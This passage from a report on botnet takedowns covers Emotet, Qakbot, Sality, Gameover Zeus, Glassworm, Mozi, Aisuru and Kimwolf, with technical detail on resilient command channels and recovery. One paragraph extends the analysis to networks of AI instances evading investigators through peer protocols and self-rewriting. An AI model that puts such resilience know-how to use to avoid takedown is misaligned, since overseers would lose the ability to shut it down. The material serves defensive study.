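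Hogan-Burney, who ran the Microsoft unit that brings these cases, and Ramsey, a lawyer who specialises in them, gave a different account in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023). They called the incident a brief outage caused by a technical mistake, and said there was no warning because the provider had seemed complicit. That account is hard to reconcile with the settlement. They are more persuasive about what has changed since. Microsoft now consults governments, outside researchers and infrastructure providers before it files a case. Courts also require a bond as security against wrongful harm, typically between $50,000 and $250,000, though even the larger sum would have come to only about 14 cents for each No-IP customer.

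There is a wider dispute over whether companies should lead takedowns at all. Lubin and Marinotti (2021), in *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*, argue that restraining orders were never meant for global cybercrime and are a poor substitute for a public policy on botnets. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that judges have always adapted such orders to new circumstances, and that victims can't wait years for better international institutions. *Civil Takedowns*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports company-led action but agrees that courts are improvising. It proposes a specialised court, with a lower standard of evidence for quick, reversible measures than for permanent ones.

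Two of the largest interventions described here, Lumen's null routes and the disconnection of McColo, were commercial decisions by carriers, which have wide discretion over the traffic on their own networks. A specialised court would not have reviewed either one. Spamhaus welcomed McColo's disconnection but assumed that it had harmed any police investigations into the company's customers. If the carriers had waited for the police, the spam might have continued for months longer, but some of the senders might have been caught.

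## Emotet and Qakbot: seized, cleaned up and rebuilt

The takedowns of Emotet and Qakbot were unusually thorough. In each case, police seized the control servers and used them to remove the malware from infected computers around the world. New versions of both appeared within ten months.

Emotet and Qakbot both began as programs for stealing from bank accounts and grew into loaders, malware whose main purpose is to install other malware. Their operators made money by giving other criminals access to the infected computers.

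### What Emotet sold

Emotet first appeared in 2014 and spread by email. A typical message carried a Word document that asked the reader to enable macros, small programs embedded in the file. If the reader agreed, a macro installed Emotet. The operators then sold access to the computer to groups that stole data or demanded ransoms, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Their customers included the people behind the Ryuk ransomware and Trickbot, the botnet that Microsoft took legal action against in October 2020.

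Each infected computer could also help to find new victims. Emotet stole the owner's messages and email passwords, which the operators used to send malicious replies within real conversations, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023), the security company ESET's research blog. A reply from a colleague is much more convincing than a message from a stranger.

Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers. Some managed infected machines, some spread the malware, some served paying customers, and some were there to make the network harder to take down. The operators arranged the control servers in tiers, so an infected laptop contacted only the outermost tier, which passed its messages inwards. Many of the outer servers were victims' computers. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, found in 2019 that infected machines acting as relays made up as much as 80% of the control servers it was tracking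 (*Emotet Redux*, 2022).

Emotet was cheap to run. Over two years, the group behind it moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure, according to the British National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

### The takeover of January 2021

The National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers. On January 26, 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of them. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands and that German police seized 17 more control servers. The National Crime Agency put the total at 700 or more servers worldwide.

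The police then used Emotet's update system. Infected computers regularly downloaded new versions of the malware, so officers replaced the next version with their own file. Computers that installed it reported to a police sinkhole. The file did not remove anything that Emotet's customers had already installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Foreign police, working with the FBI, made the replacement on servers in their own countries.

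The file also contained a timer. At 1 p.m. on April 25, by each computer's own clock, it removed the entries that made Emotet start. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that Germany's federal police, who led this part of the operation, had delayed the removal to collect evidence and give owners a chance to clean their machines completely.

The number of computers the police cleaned is less certain. The FBI identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 1, 2020 and January 17, 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States, but many of those infections had probably ended before the takedown. German police counted just over 50,000 systems redirected to their servers. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number cleaned in April at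 roughly one million, which was also its estimate of the botnet's overall size. The German figure is more plausible as a count of machines still in contact, because Black Lotus Labs had seen an average of about 40,000 a day in 2019.

Accounts of the arrests differ too. The Record reported that Ukrainian police had announced two arrests. Krebs on Security cited a police statement saying only that officers had identified two Ukrainians who kept the infrastructure running. In a talk on the German investigation, Bertram described searches involving one accused person and two witnesses in Ukraine, followed by questioning. In any case, most observers believed the core group was in Russia, where none of the eight countries could make an arrest.

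### Emotet's return through Trickbot

*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) recounts how other loaders, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, took over Emotet's role once it was gone. Researchers saw no new Emotet activity for almost ten months, apart from some leftover emails in the first few weeks.

On the evening of November 14, 2021, computers infected with Trickbot began downloading a new program. An automated system at the security company G DATA identified it as Emotet. Analysts there doubted the result because the botnet no longer existed, but they were convinced after checking manually (cyber.wtf, 2021). Somebody seemed to have compiled the program just before sending it out. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) documents that the new Emotet was sending malicious emails again by the next day.

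Trickbot, which Emotet had once installed on its victims' computers, was now installing Emotet. It could do this because it had survived Microsoft's lawsuit and a separate operation by US Cyber Command in late 2020. G DATA (2021) concluded that the old Emotet botnet had apparently been destroyed for good. The operators were starting again on computers that Trickbot had already infected, and the police had not lost control of the machines they had cleaned.

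The partner probably had a commercial reason to help. The ransomware group Conti had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports that researchers at the security company AdvIntel believed Conti's members pushed for its return. Boyarchuk and colleagues also described this as a common view, but neither account establishes who decided to bring Emotet back.

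### How much of Emotet came back

The new botnet had far fewer infected machines. Its control servers were running in November 2021, but the number of machines did not rise much until the middle of January. By early March, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 different machines in 179 countries, or roughly 1,200 new machines a day. The FBI had identified 1.6 million before the takedown, or about 5,500 a day. The comparison is rough, because police had access to Emotet's own servers while Black Lotus Labs was watching traffic from outside. The new version also appeared to have stopped using victims' computers as relays.

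Emotet's spam volume recovered much better. NetSec.news' *Emotet is Once Again the Biggest Malware Threat* reported that the security company Check Point ranked it the most widespread malware in the world in March 2022. That November, after a pause of nearly four months, it was sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day, close to its historical average, according to Proofpoint's *A Comprehensive Look at Emotet’s Fall 2022 Return*. The botnet may have grown since March, but it also had many stolen email accounts to send from. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* counted more than 300,000 sets of stolen email credentials within a few months in 2022.

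Emotet regained its former place by some measures and in some months, but did not hold it for long. In July 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet, and ESET saw a sharp drop in infections. In March 2023, the operators tried three different email campaigns, the first of which still used Word macros. Emotet went quiet at the beginning of April and was still inactive when ESET published its analysis that July.

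ESET thought the most likely explanation was that the operators had failed to find another good way into victims' computers. If so, a change to the default settings of Microsoft Office had an effect on Emotet that the seizure of 700 servers had not. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qakbot's operators had also depended on malicious documents and Qakbot was thriving in early 2023. Emotet's operators may also have changed. Proofpoint noticed basic mistakes in the setup of Emotet's servers in late 2022 and suggested that new operators might be responsible. ESET mentioned unconfirmed rumours that somebody had bought part or all of the botnet in January 2023.

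### Qakbot and the FBI's removal command

Qakbot had closer ties to ransomware. Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023) describes how its operators charged other criminals for access to infected computers. Their customers included Conti, REvil and Black Basta. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says investigators found evidence that the operators received fees connected with about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Qakbot accounted for nearly a third of the loader infections that the security company ReliaQuest saw in the first half of 2023.

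The Qakbot takedown began on August 25, 2023, and involved the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia. FBI agents got into the panel the operators used to manage the botnet. The agents redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers and instructed infected computers to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot.

This time the FBI gave the removal command itself, under a warrant signed on August 21, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. Qakbot's removal had no three-month wait like Emotet's. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller left other malware in place, so a company with ransomware already on its network still had to find and remove it.

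Investigators identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. As with Emotet, far fewer could be cleaned. Krebs on Security reported that the FBI had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines. The authorities also seized 52 servers, according to Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector*, and more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

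US officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone, The Record reported. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, later wrote that Qakbot's developers were still free. They had also found evidence that people linked to Qakbot kept working throughout the takedown. An email campaign that began in early August was spreading ransomware and a program for remotely controlling victims' computers. Data in the malicious files matched a computer used to prepare earlier Qakbot campaigns.

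The campaign continued after the FBI seized the servers. Cisco Talos, which attributed the campaign to Qakbot's operators with moderate confidence, concluded that the police had captured their control servers but probably not the separate system they used to send email. The group could therefore still reach new victims, despite losing its existing ones.

Qakbot itself reappeared on December 11, when Microsoft found a small campaign aimed at the hospitality industry, whose sender posed as an employee of the US tax authority. The malware had been generated that same day and had a version number new to Microsoft. The Hacker News (2023) reported that the security company Zscaler found it was a 64-bit program. This suggests that at least one person still had the source code and was working on it.

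### The alleged leader and the change of tactics

On May 22, 2025, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, accusing him of developing Qakbot from 2008 and leading the group behind it. He was not in custody, and they believed he was in Russia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*. No court has tested the allegations, but they give an unusually detailed account of what a botnet's operators did after losing it.

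Prosecutors allege that Gallyamov and his partners continued to break into companies without a botnet. They would flood an employee's inbox by signing the person up for many email subscriptions. Someone posing as the company's IT department would then offer to fix the problem, and try to persuade the employee to run malicious code or grant access to the company's computers. As before, the group passed this access to ransomware gangs in return for a share of any ransom.

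The payments listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) suggest that the new method could be as profitable per victim as the botnet had been. Before the takedown, the largest share Gallyamov allegedly received from a single ransom was about 19.2 bitcoin, in December 2022. In January 2025, he allegedly received about 19.8 bitcoin from an attack on a Pennsylvania technology company, and a week later another 9.4 from an attack on an insurer in Maryland. Prosecutors choose examples to support their case, so these payments don't show how many victims the group had in total. The new method probably reached fewer companies, because somebody had to research each one and talk to its staff.

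The FBI made a second seizure in April 2025, and prosecutors asked a court to let them keep more than $24 million in total. Most of the $15 million increase since 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin, because the first seizure included more than 170 bitcoin and the second added only about 30.

### What each takedown left behind

| | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers identified | About 1.6 million | More than 700,000 |
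| Computers redirected or cleaned | More than 50,000 redirected | Tens of thousands cleaned |
| Servers taken | At least 700 | 52 |
| Leaders | Core group believed to be in Russia | Alleged leader still free in May 2025 |
| Time until a new version appeared | 292 days | 108 days |
| What returned | About 130,000 machines in the first four months, and spam at its earlier average | A small email campaign, then allegedly attacks without a botnet |

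Qakbot took little more than a third as long as Emotet to reappear, but much less of it came back, so the date of the first new sample is a poor measure of recovery on its own. A developer who still has the source code can produce a new version in a day, but infecting tens of thousands of computers takes longer and usually requires help. Emotet's operators got that help from Trickbot, while nobody seems to have helped Qakbot's operators on a comparable scale.

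In both cases the source code survived. Emotet returned with new encryption, and its developers later converted it to a 64-bit program, which would have been very hard without the original code. Code like this fits on a memory stick, and police who seize hundreds of servers can't know whether someone has kept another copy.

The botnets' customers also remained after the takedowns, and they may have mattered more to rebuilding than the code did. Conti reportedly wanted Emotet, its old supplier, back, and Black Basta allegedly kept paying Gallyamov for access after Qakbot was gone. While Emotet was offline, ransomware groups could buy from its competitors, so the fall in Emotet infections overstates how much harm the takedown prevented.

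Losing $8.6 million seems to have hurt Qakbot's operators without stopping them. The second seizure suggests that the alleged leader still had funds or was earning more. A group might also need little money to start again. Emotet's infrastructure cost about $250,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of what the group moved through its accounts on one cryptocurrency platform.

The infected machines were the easiest part to replace, and the operators could restart without any of them, even if police removed almost every copy of the malware. This supports the part of the claim that discounts the number of copies, at least for operations that people control.

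The takedowns had some success even though both botnets came back. Emotet was absent for more than nine months, and its successor had far fewer machines when Black Lotus Labs counted them. Qakbot went from being the leading loader to a small campaign, and its alleged leader turned to a method that takes more work for each victim. These two cases are famous partly because the botnets came back. Srizbi, which never recovered after McColo was disconnected, gets much less attention, so Emotet and Qakbot are weak evidence of how often takedowns are permanent.

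Emotet's operators had arranged their servers in tiers partly to withstand this kind of attack, and the design did make the police's job harder. The police took almost two years to map the network, then captured it in a single coordinated action. A different botnet later helped bring Emotet back.

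## Structural resilience: networks without a central server

Emotet's tiers of relays still led to central servers that police could seize. Other operators have built botnets with no central server, or with several ways for infected machines to find a replacement server. These designs are meant to provide structural resilience, which means that losing some parts doesn't stop the operation.

A network's resilience depends on which parts someone removes. A botnet of 10,000 laptops that relies on a single domain name would survive the loss of 9,000 laptops but not the loss of that domain. A peer-to-peer network has no such domain, but it can fail if defenders corrupt the lists its machines use to find one another.

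### Three ways to find orders without a fixed address

Conficker, a self-copying program, began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine used a formula to generate a new list of domain names from the date, then tried to contact them. The operators could run the same formula, register one of the names in advance and wait for infected machines to connect.

Suspending one domain name gains defenders very little, because the malware will soon generate a new list. If its formula produces 1,000 names a week, as the one in Gameover Zeus did, defenders have to block 52,000 a year, while the operator needs only one of them. But defenders can also work out the names in advance by extracting the formula from the malware, as researchers did with Torpig and Microsoft did with Necurs.

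In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of other infected machines, called peers. The operator gives an instruction to a few of them, and it spreads as machines contact the peers on their lists. Most home computers sit behind a router or firewall that lets them contact other machines but blocks incoming connections. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, found that between 60% and 87% of the machines it listed were of this kind. The network depends on the minority that can accept connections. The operators of all the botnets still active at the time also signed their commands with a cryptographic key, so infected machines would reject forged commands, including any from defenders telling the malware to delete itself.

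Operators can also post the address of their current server somewhere public that nobody wants to switch off, such as in a calendar entry or in a note attached to a transaction on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers copy and nobody can edit afterwards). The malware reads the latest note and connects to the address in it. Kimwolf's operators adopted a lookup of this kind in December 2025. A hosting company can still disconnect the server, which is an ordinary rented machine, but the operators can direct every infected machine to a new one by posting another note. *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the operators of Glassworm, the botnet that targeted software developers, did this about 50 times in one campaign.

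### Sality's eighteen years without a server

Sality began in 2003 as malware with central servers, and its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) attributes Sality's long life to its peer-to-peer structure and to the way it spread. Sality attached itself to program files, which people then carried to other computers on removable drives or through shared folders. An owner could clean a computer and then reinfect it from an old USB stick, with no effort from the operator.

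The malware could only install other programs. For its last eight years, it mostly installed one that watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own, so that payments went to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. If the operator never spent the coins, they would have been worth about $1.35 million at their peak in January 2025. That is a small income for so many years, but one person could live on it because the network largely ran itself. The operator could also cause other harm at short notice. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality's machines flooded a Ukrainian forum discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

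Every 40 minutes, each machine infected with Sality checked whether the peers on its list still answered. Peers that answered gained reputation, while those that didn't lost it and eventually dropped off the list. This routine repaired the network as computers went offline and made it harder to infiltrate. To insert sinkholes, Rossow and colleagues had to follow Sality's rules strictly until the sinkholes had earned a good reputation. The sinkholes' addresses then spread to many machines, but the researchers found no way to remove established peers from the lists of machines behind firewalls. They judged the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

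Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who co-wrote the survey, also took part in the operation that cut Sality off on August 31, 2026. He called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike's machines joined the network as peers. They first invalidated the genuine entries in the reachable machines' peer lists, then filled the gaps with sinkholes. CrowdStrike could not contact the machines behind firewalls, but those machines contacted the sinkholes during their routine checks, and the sinkholes then emptied those machines' lists as well. A machine whose list contained only sinkholes had no route back to the operator.

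At the same time, the authorities acted against the web addresses from which Sality downloaded programs, because some machines still held a valid list of those addresses. Rossow and colleagues had warned that although Sality had no backup command channel, a program it had already installed might download something new and restore contact.

The operation left the malware on the infected computers, and police announced no arrests. As of early December 2026, Sality was not publicly known to have returned, but three months is a short time to judge by, since Emotet came back after more than nine months.

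### The cost of letting anyone join

Sality's machines accepted any reachable computer that gave the right answers. Rossow and colleagues argue that peer-to-peer botnets can't easily avoid this, because securely checking who is joining would require a trusted central authority, which these networks are designed to do without. A computer that catches Sality from a USB stick has to be able to join without the operator's help. Building a secret password into the malware wouldn't help much, since a defender could infect a test machine and read it. Defenders can therefore get in through the same open process that the network uses to replace lost machines.

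Operators can make it harder to join the network, as Sality did with reputation scores and Gameover Zeus did by automatically blocking addresses that made contact too often. These measures slow impostors down but can't exclude one that behaves exactly like an infected machine for long enough. If an operator instead approved every new machine personally, the network could not grow without the operator, and the approval system would be a chokepoint.

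According to CrowdStrike, Sality was also weak because nobody could repair its protocol, the rules its machines used to communicate. An updated version would have competed with the old one for the same program files, splitting the botnet in two. Something similar had already happened when version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, but version 3 kept running. In 2026 there were still two separate networks, which used different keys and could not communicate with each other.

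AI instances that relied on one another for work or instructions would face a similar choice. If they accepted help from any instance that followed the right protocol, investigators could run one of their own. They could require a secret key instead, but each new copy would need it, and investigators who seized one machine might obtain it. The comparison is limited, because an AI system might be better than Sality at noticing odd behavior in a peer, and it could rewrite its own protocol.

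### Gameover Zeus and the value of being able to change

Sality had both weaknesses, so its case can't show how much each one mattered. Gameover Zeus is a useful test because its operators could update it, with infected machines passing new versions of the malware to one another. It appeared in September 2011 as a peer-to-peer version of the malware Zeus, and seemed designed to withstand the attacks that defenders routinely made on the older, centralised versions.

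They also had a backup for machines that had gone seven days without an update. Such a machine tried a set of built-in addresses to get a fresh list of peers, and if those failed, it tried the week's 1,000 generated domains. In tests, Rossow and colleagues redirected some connections to their own sinkholes. They concluded that a full attack would succeed only temporarily unless defenders also dealt with the backup, which would require several domain registries to cooperate during the attack on the peer lists.

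The 2014 takedown combined these measures. CrowdStrike describes manipulating the peer lists as the same class of technique it later used on Sality, and a US court ordered registries to redirect the generated domains. The ability to update did not save the network, because an update has to reach the infected machines through some channel, and defenders who corrupt every channel at once also block the repair. Updating helps an operator who notices the attack early enough or changes the network before anyone attacks.

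Kelihos, a botnet used mainly for spam, shows the benefit of changing early. Rossow and colleagues found it easy to attack because a machine would replace its whole list of peers with one sent by a stranger. Researchers took over its first two versions in September 2011 and March 2012. By the time of the survey, a third version was running with much the same weakness. Unlike Sality, which stayed the same while researchers studied it, this version had its encryption and protocol changed so often by its operators that researchers had to keep studying it.

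| Botnet | How hard it was to isolate machines | Backup if the peers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Easy, but researchers had to keep up with frequent changes | A built-in domain that led to other infected machines |
| ZeroAccess | Feasible over time, because false entries would spread by themselves | None found |
| Gameover Zeus | Difficult, with limits on how fast defenders could work | Built-in addresses, then 1,000 generated domains a week |
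| Sality | Very difficult for machines behind firewalls | None, apart from programs it had already installed |

The survey also gives a reason not to infer a botnet's resilience from its age. ZeroAccess, which installed other malware, was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets of its time, although the researchers thought it relatively easy to sinkhole. Sality outlived Gameover Zeus by 12 years, even though it had no backup channel and nobody could fix its protocol. This may be partly because Gameover Zeus robbed bank accounts, while Sality stole fairly small sums in its later years. A botnet can persist for years because the few people able to take it down are busy with more harmful ones.

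### Four channels at the same moment

Glassworm spread through infected add-ons for code editors and through packages of reusable code. Its operators also used stolen passwords to insert malware into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They sent instructions in four ways:

- notes on the Solana blockchain that gave the addresses of control servers
- settings stored in the peer-to-peer network of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system
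- the titles of events in Google Calendar, which gave locations on the control servers
- direct connections to rented servers

At 14:00 UTC on May 26, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted all four of Glassworm's channels. Earlier reports had suggested that the botnet was unkillable because nobody can remove an entry from a blockchain, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*. CrowdStrike said it had taken over several of the Solana wallets, the accounts that the malware watched for notes. iTnews inferred that CrowdStrike had also surrounded the relevant part of the BitTorrent network with its own machines, but it declined to give details. Infected machines now contact an address that CrowdStrike runs. The old notes may well stay on the blockchain forever, but they are of little use to the operators if infected machines no longer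 follow them to the operators' servers.

A simple calculation shows why several channels are hard to cut. Suppose there are k channels and defenders have a probability p of removing each. If success against one tells us nothing about success against another, the probability of removing all of them is

p × p × … × p = p^k

If defenders have a 90% chance of removing each of four channels, their chance of removing all four is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. At least one channel would therefore survive about a third of the time. To have a 90% chance of removing all four, defenders would need about a 97.4% chance against each.

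Channels are rarely independent. Three of Glassworm's four channels helped machines find the control servers, so seizing those servers would have interrupted all three for a while. A team that has taken the malware apart is likely to understand every channel in it, and a team that has misunderstood it may fail at several. Such links usually help the defenders. If each of four channels has a 90% chance of being removed, the chance of removing all four is 90% when they always fall or survive together, and 60% when no two ever survive together. Independence gives about 66%, so it is close to the most pessimistic assumption.

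Timing also affects the chance of removing each channel. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of removing one channel on Monday, but the attempt warns the operators, who protect the other three so that defenders have only a 50% chance of removing each on Tuesday. The probability of removing all four is then 0.9 × 0.5^3, or about 0.11. This calculation includes only the channels that defenders know about. If the operators have a fifth that nobody has found, removing the other four won't cut them off.

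Glassworm may have had something like this. On June 9 and 10, two weeks after the takedown, someone uploaded two infected code-editor add-ons to the Open VSX marketplace. They were copies of other people's real add-ons, and they looked for instructions on a Solana wallet that had not appeared in earlier reports about Glassworm. Edwards attributed them to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence because the methods were closely similar. The earliest note Edwards found on the wallet dated from May 23, three days before the takedown. The developer had therefore prepared this channel before the takedown, either as a spare or for a separate campaign.

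Edwards reported that Open VSX removed the add-ons quickly, and the server they pointed to wasn't delivering further malware when Edwards examined it. But in October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two more malicious add-ons in a group linked to Glassworm, which had thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

These reports show that somebody was infecting new machines with Glassworm's methods, but not that the operators regained the machines they lost in May. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against such groups, told CyberScoop that the aim was to make the operators spend time and money on rebuilding, and that this might not eliminate them entirely.

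### Infections that remain when nobody is in control

Conficker's makers abandoned it long ago, and defenders have directed its machines to sinkholes since 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used six years of sinkhole records to measure how fast the infections disappeared, and found that nearly a million machines still had the malware.

In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37% a year. At that rate, it halves about every 18 months and takes around ten years to fall by 99%. The researchers suggested that some of this decline might have come from people buying new computers or upgrading Windows, rather than from efforts to remove Conficker.

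Asghari and colleagues also compared countries that had national centres for helping people clean their machines with countries that didn't. Germany, Australia and Ireland all had such centres, but the researchers found no evidence that these reduced infections any faster. Differences between countries had more to do with how developed their computer systems were and how much unlicensed software people used. This is much less encouraging than the Coreflood case, in which American infections fell sharply after internet providers warned their customers. One possible reason for the difference is that Conficker no longer did anything, and some providers may have thought it wasn't worth bothering their customers about.

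The remaining Conficker infections were still a sign of trouble, because a computer that has gone years without the update that blocks Conficker is probably open to other malware. Up to 10% of the machines in Gameover Zeus also had Conficker, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

Unlike Conficker, Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, has shrunk only modestly. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its machines a program that shut the malware down, and many people thought Mozi was finished. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) tracked the botnet for ten months in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. Half of the infections it followed lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the number of infected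 devices stayed steady because they kept infecting one another.

Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions and no new instructions, and the most recent security flaw it exploits dates from 2022. But the botnet can still grow when suitable devices come online. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, probably because somebody had connected a batch of old equipment.

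Mozi has no central server, but some of its machines matter far more than others. Devices stay on their neighbours' lists for as long as they respond, so the ones that are always on accumulate connections. Only 83 devices, about 0.02% of the network, were active throughout the study, and 71% of the other machines had listed at least one of them. Removing those 83 might damage the network more than removing thousands of devices at random. Until somebody removes them, the remaining machines will keep passing on the old instructions, and Mohammed and colleagues think the original operators could still retake control of them.

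## Recovery and adaptation: what comes back and who rebuilds it

Mozi's devices keep infecting one another with nobody in charge, but most botnets that return after a takedown do so because somebody rebuilds them. Measuring a recovery requires both the time until the botnet works again and the share of its former level that it regains, because a return can be quick but small, as Qakbot's was.

Together the two numbers give an estimate of how much activity a takedown prevented. Suppose a botnet is silent for T days and then runs at a steady share s of its former level. Over the first W days, its output as a fraction of what it would have produced at that former level is

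s × (W − T) / W

### Aisuru before and after the seizure

Outsiders can rarely fill in both numbers, but they can for Aisuru. The security company Bitsight had been recording the orders that Aisuru's control servers sent out since February 2026, several weeks before authorities seized the servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets on March 19. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports about 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure. The count then fell to zero overnight. Bitsight saw no more commands until April 15, 27 days later, and from then on the average was about 521 a day, or one third of the earlier rate. Over the first 90 days, that gives

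0.334 × (90 − 27) / 90 ≈ 0.23

Aisuru's operators therefore sent about 23% of the commands expected without a takedown, or roughly 33,000 instead of 140,000.

Part of the silence may be a gap in observation. Bitsight lost its connection to Aisuru's servers when the commands stopped, and regained contact only after finding a new version of the malware that used a different domain. The operators could have been attacking for days or weeks by then. They were certainly active in the week of March 24, when Bitsight counted 123 control server addresses it had never seen before. The takedown still looks effective if attacks resumed at the later rate after only a week, which would make the 90-day figure 31%, or immediately, which would make it 33%.

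The choice of baseline makes more difference. Commands peaked at 3,131 on March 3, during the three weeks before the seizure, but Bitsight logged only 686 on the last day. Measured against that day, Aisuru regained about three quarters of its former level. A single day is clearly a worse baseline than three weeks, though three weeks is also short for a business whose customers order attacks irregularly.

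Attack commands also measure only one of the things a botnet can do, so a defender who counted only attacks might have concluded in July that Aisuru was finished. When Bitsight wrote its analysis, some time after early July, it was no longer seeing new attack commands, yet Aisuru had five working control servers. At the end of June the operators had begun installing relay software on infected machines, which lets strangers send their internet traffic through the owner's connection. KrebsOnSecurity had reported in October 2025 that the operators were already renting out the connections of hundreds of thousands of devices, and described this as less conspicuous and more lucrative than attacks.

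### Coming back the same, or coming back harder to stop

Aisuru's operators at first recovered without adapting, so the same takedown could have worked again. Their infected machines found the current control server by looking up a domain whose public record contained the server's encoded address. The registrar suspended that domain around the time of the seizure. The operators replaced it with another domain with the same ending, which a registrar could also suspend.

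They also became more dependent on each server. Before the takedown, they had added an average of 31 new server addresses a week, and two thirds of the addresses Bitsight recorded appeared on only one day. After mid-April, most commands came from one server at a time, the first for about a month and the second for about six weeks. Seizing one server in May would probably have interrupted more of Aisuru's attacks than seizing one in early March.

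Bitsight suggests that the earlier turnover happened because servers were hard to keep online while so many people were trying to remove them. By summer the operation seemed smaller and "a little forgotten". If that is right, the operators could keep a server for weeks because defenders had turned to other things. In that case, the servers' long life is a sign of persistence but little evidence of structural resilience.

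Kimwolf's operators adapted after the takedowns of December 2025. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a version of the malware that it discovered on February 3, 2026. Infected machines looked up their control server on the Ethereum blockchain through any of five public gateways, which they tried in random order, so blocking one gateway achieved little. If the lookup failed, they tried a backup server hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. Unit 42 concluded that the developers had added these defences in direct response to the takedowns.

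The operators had made the directory hard to remove, but a mistake in setting up the servers listed in it made those servers easier to find. From December 18, they set up a new group of control servers, apparently by copying the configuration of the first one. The copies included a cryptographic key that should be unique to each server. Unit 42 noticed the same key on several machines, searched for others and found 22 servers, all in one block of addresses in Saint Petersburg.

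Authorities seized Kimwolf's control infrastructure in March despite the improvements. The blockchain lookup may have helped the operators reconnect to their machines afterwards, but nobody has published a before-and-after count for Kimwolf like the one for Aisuru, so it's hard to say how much it helped.

The same lookup later appeared in the relay software that Aisuru's operators were installing in June. The software checks Ethereum first and tries ordinary domains only if that fails. Bitsight links this design to the operators' repeated loss of domains. Unit 42 believes one group runs both botnets, so the group may have reused what it had learned with Kimwolf. Aisuru's adaptation came about three months after the seizure and in a new product.

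### The arrest of Kimwolf's alleged operator

On May 20, 2026, police in Ontario arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). He faces three computer-crime charges in Canada and one in the United States, where he could be sentenced to up to ten years. Police had searched his home and taken several devices on March 19, the day of the server seizures.

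Prosecutors say they connected Butler to Kimwolf through IP addresses, online accounts, payment records and messages, obtained by legal process from the companies that held them. This evidence has little to do with the botnet's technical design, and a blockchain lookup offers no protection against it. KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February after following his email addresses and his posts on crime forums and chat servers. By its account of the complaint, he did little to separate his real identity from his criminal one. He is also accused of ordering a "swatting" attack, a false emergency report meant to send armed police to somebody's home, against the founder of Synthient. That company had helped to close the security weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread.

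The activity continued after the arrest. Bitsight found that Kimwolf had been searching home networks for more devices to infect since at least June 5, a little over two weeks later. On July 7, Bitsight recorded Kimwolf's servers sending the same instructions, through the same relay server, that Aisuru's had sent the week before. Some of this could have been automatic. But in late June the operators moved Aisuru to new domains and changed how infected machines log in to the control server, and changing the login requires somebody to edit the code. The simplest explanation is that at least one other person had a copy of the code.

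The arrest may still have helped. The remaining people may be less skilled or more cautious, and Bitsight's data stop too early to show whether the botnets later declined. But an arrest ends an operation only if no one else is able and willing to continue it.

### Operation Endgame: taking it down again

European and North American police expect some of their targets to rebuild, so since May 2024 they have carried out a series of takedowns under the name Operation Endgame.

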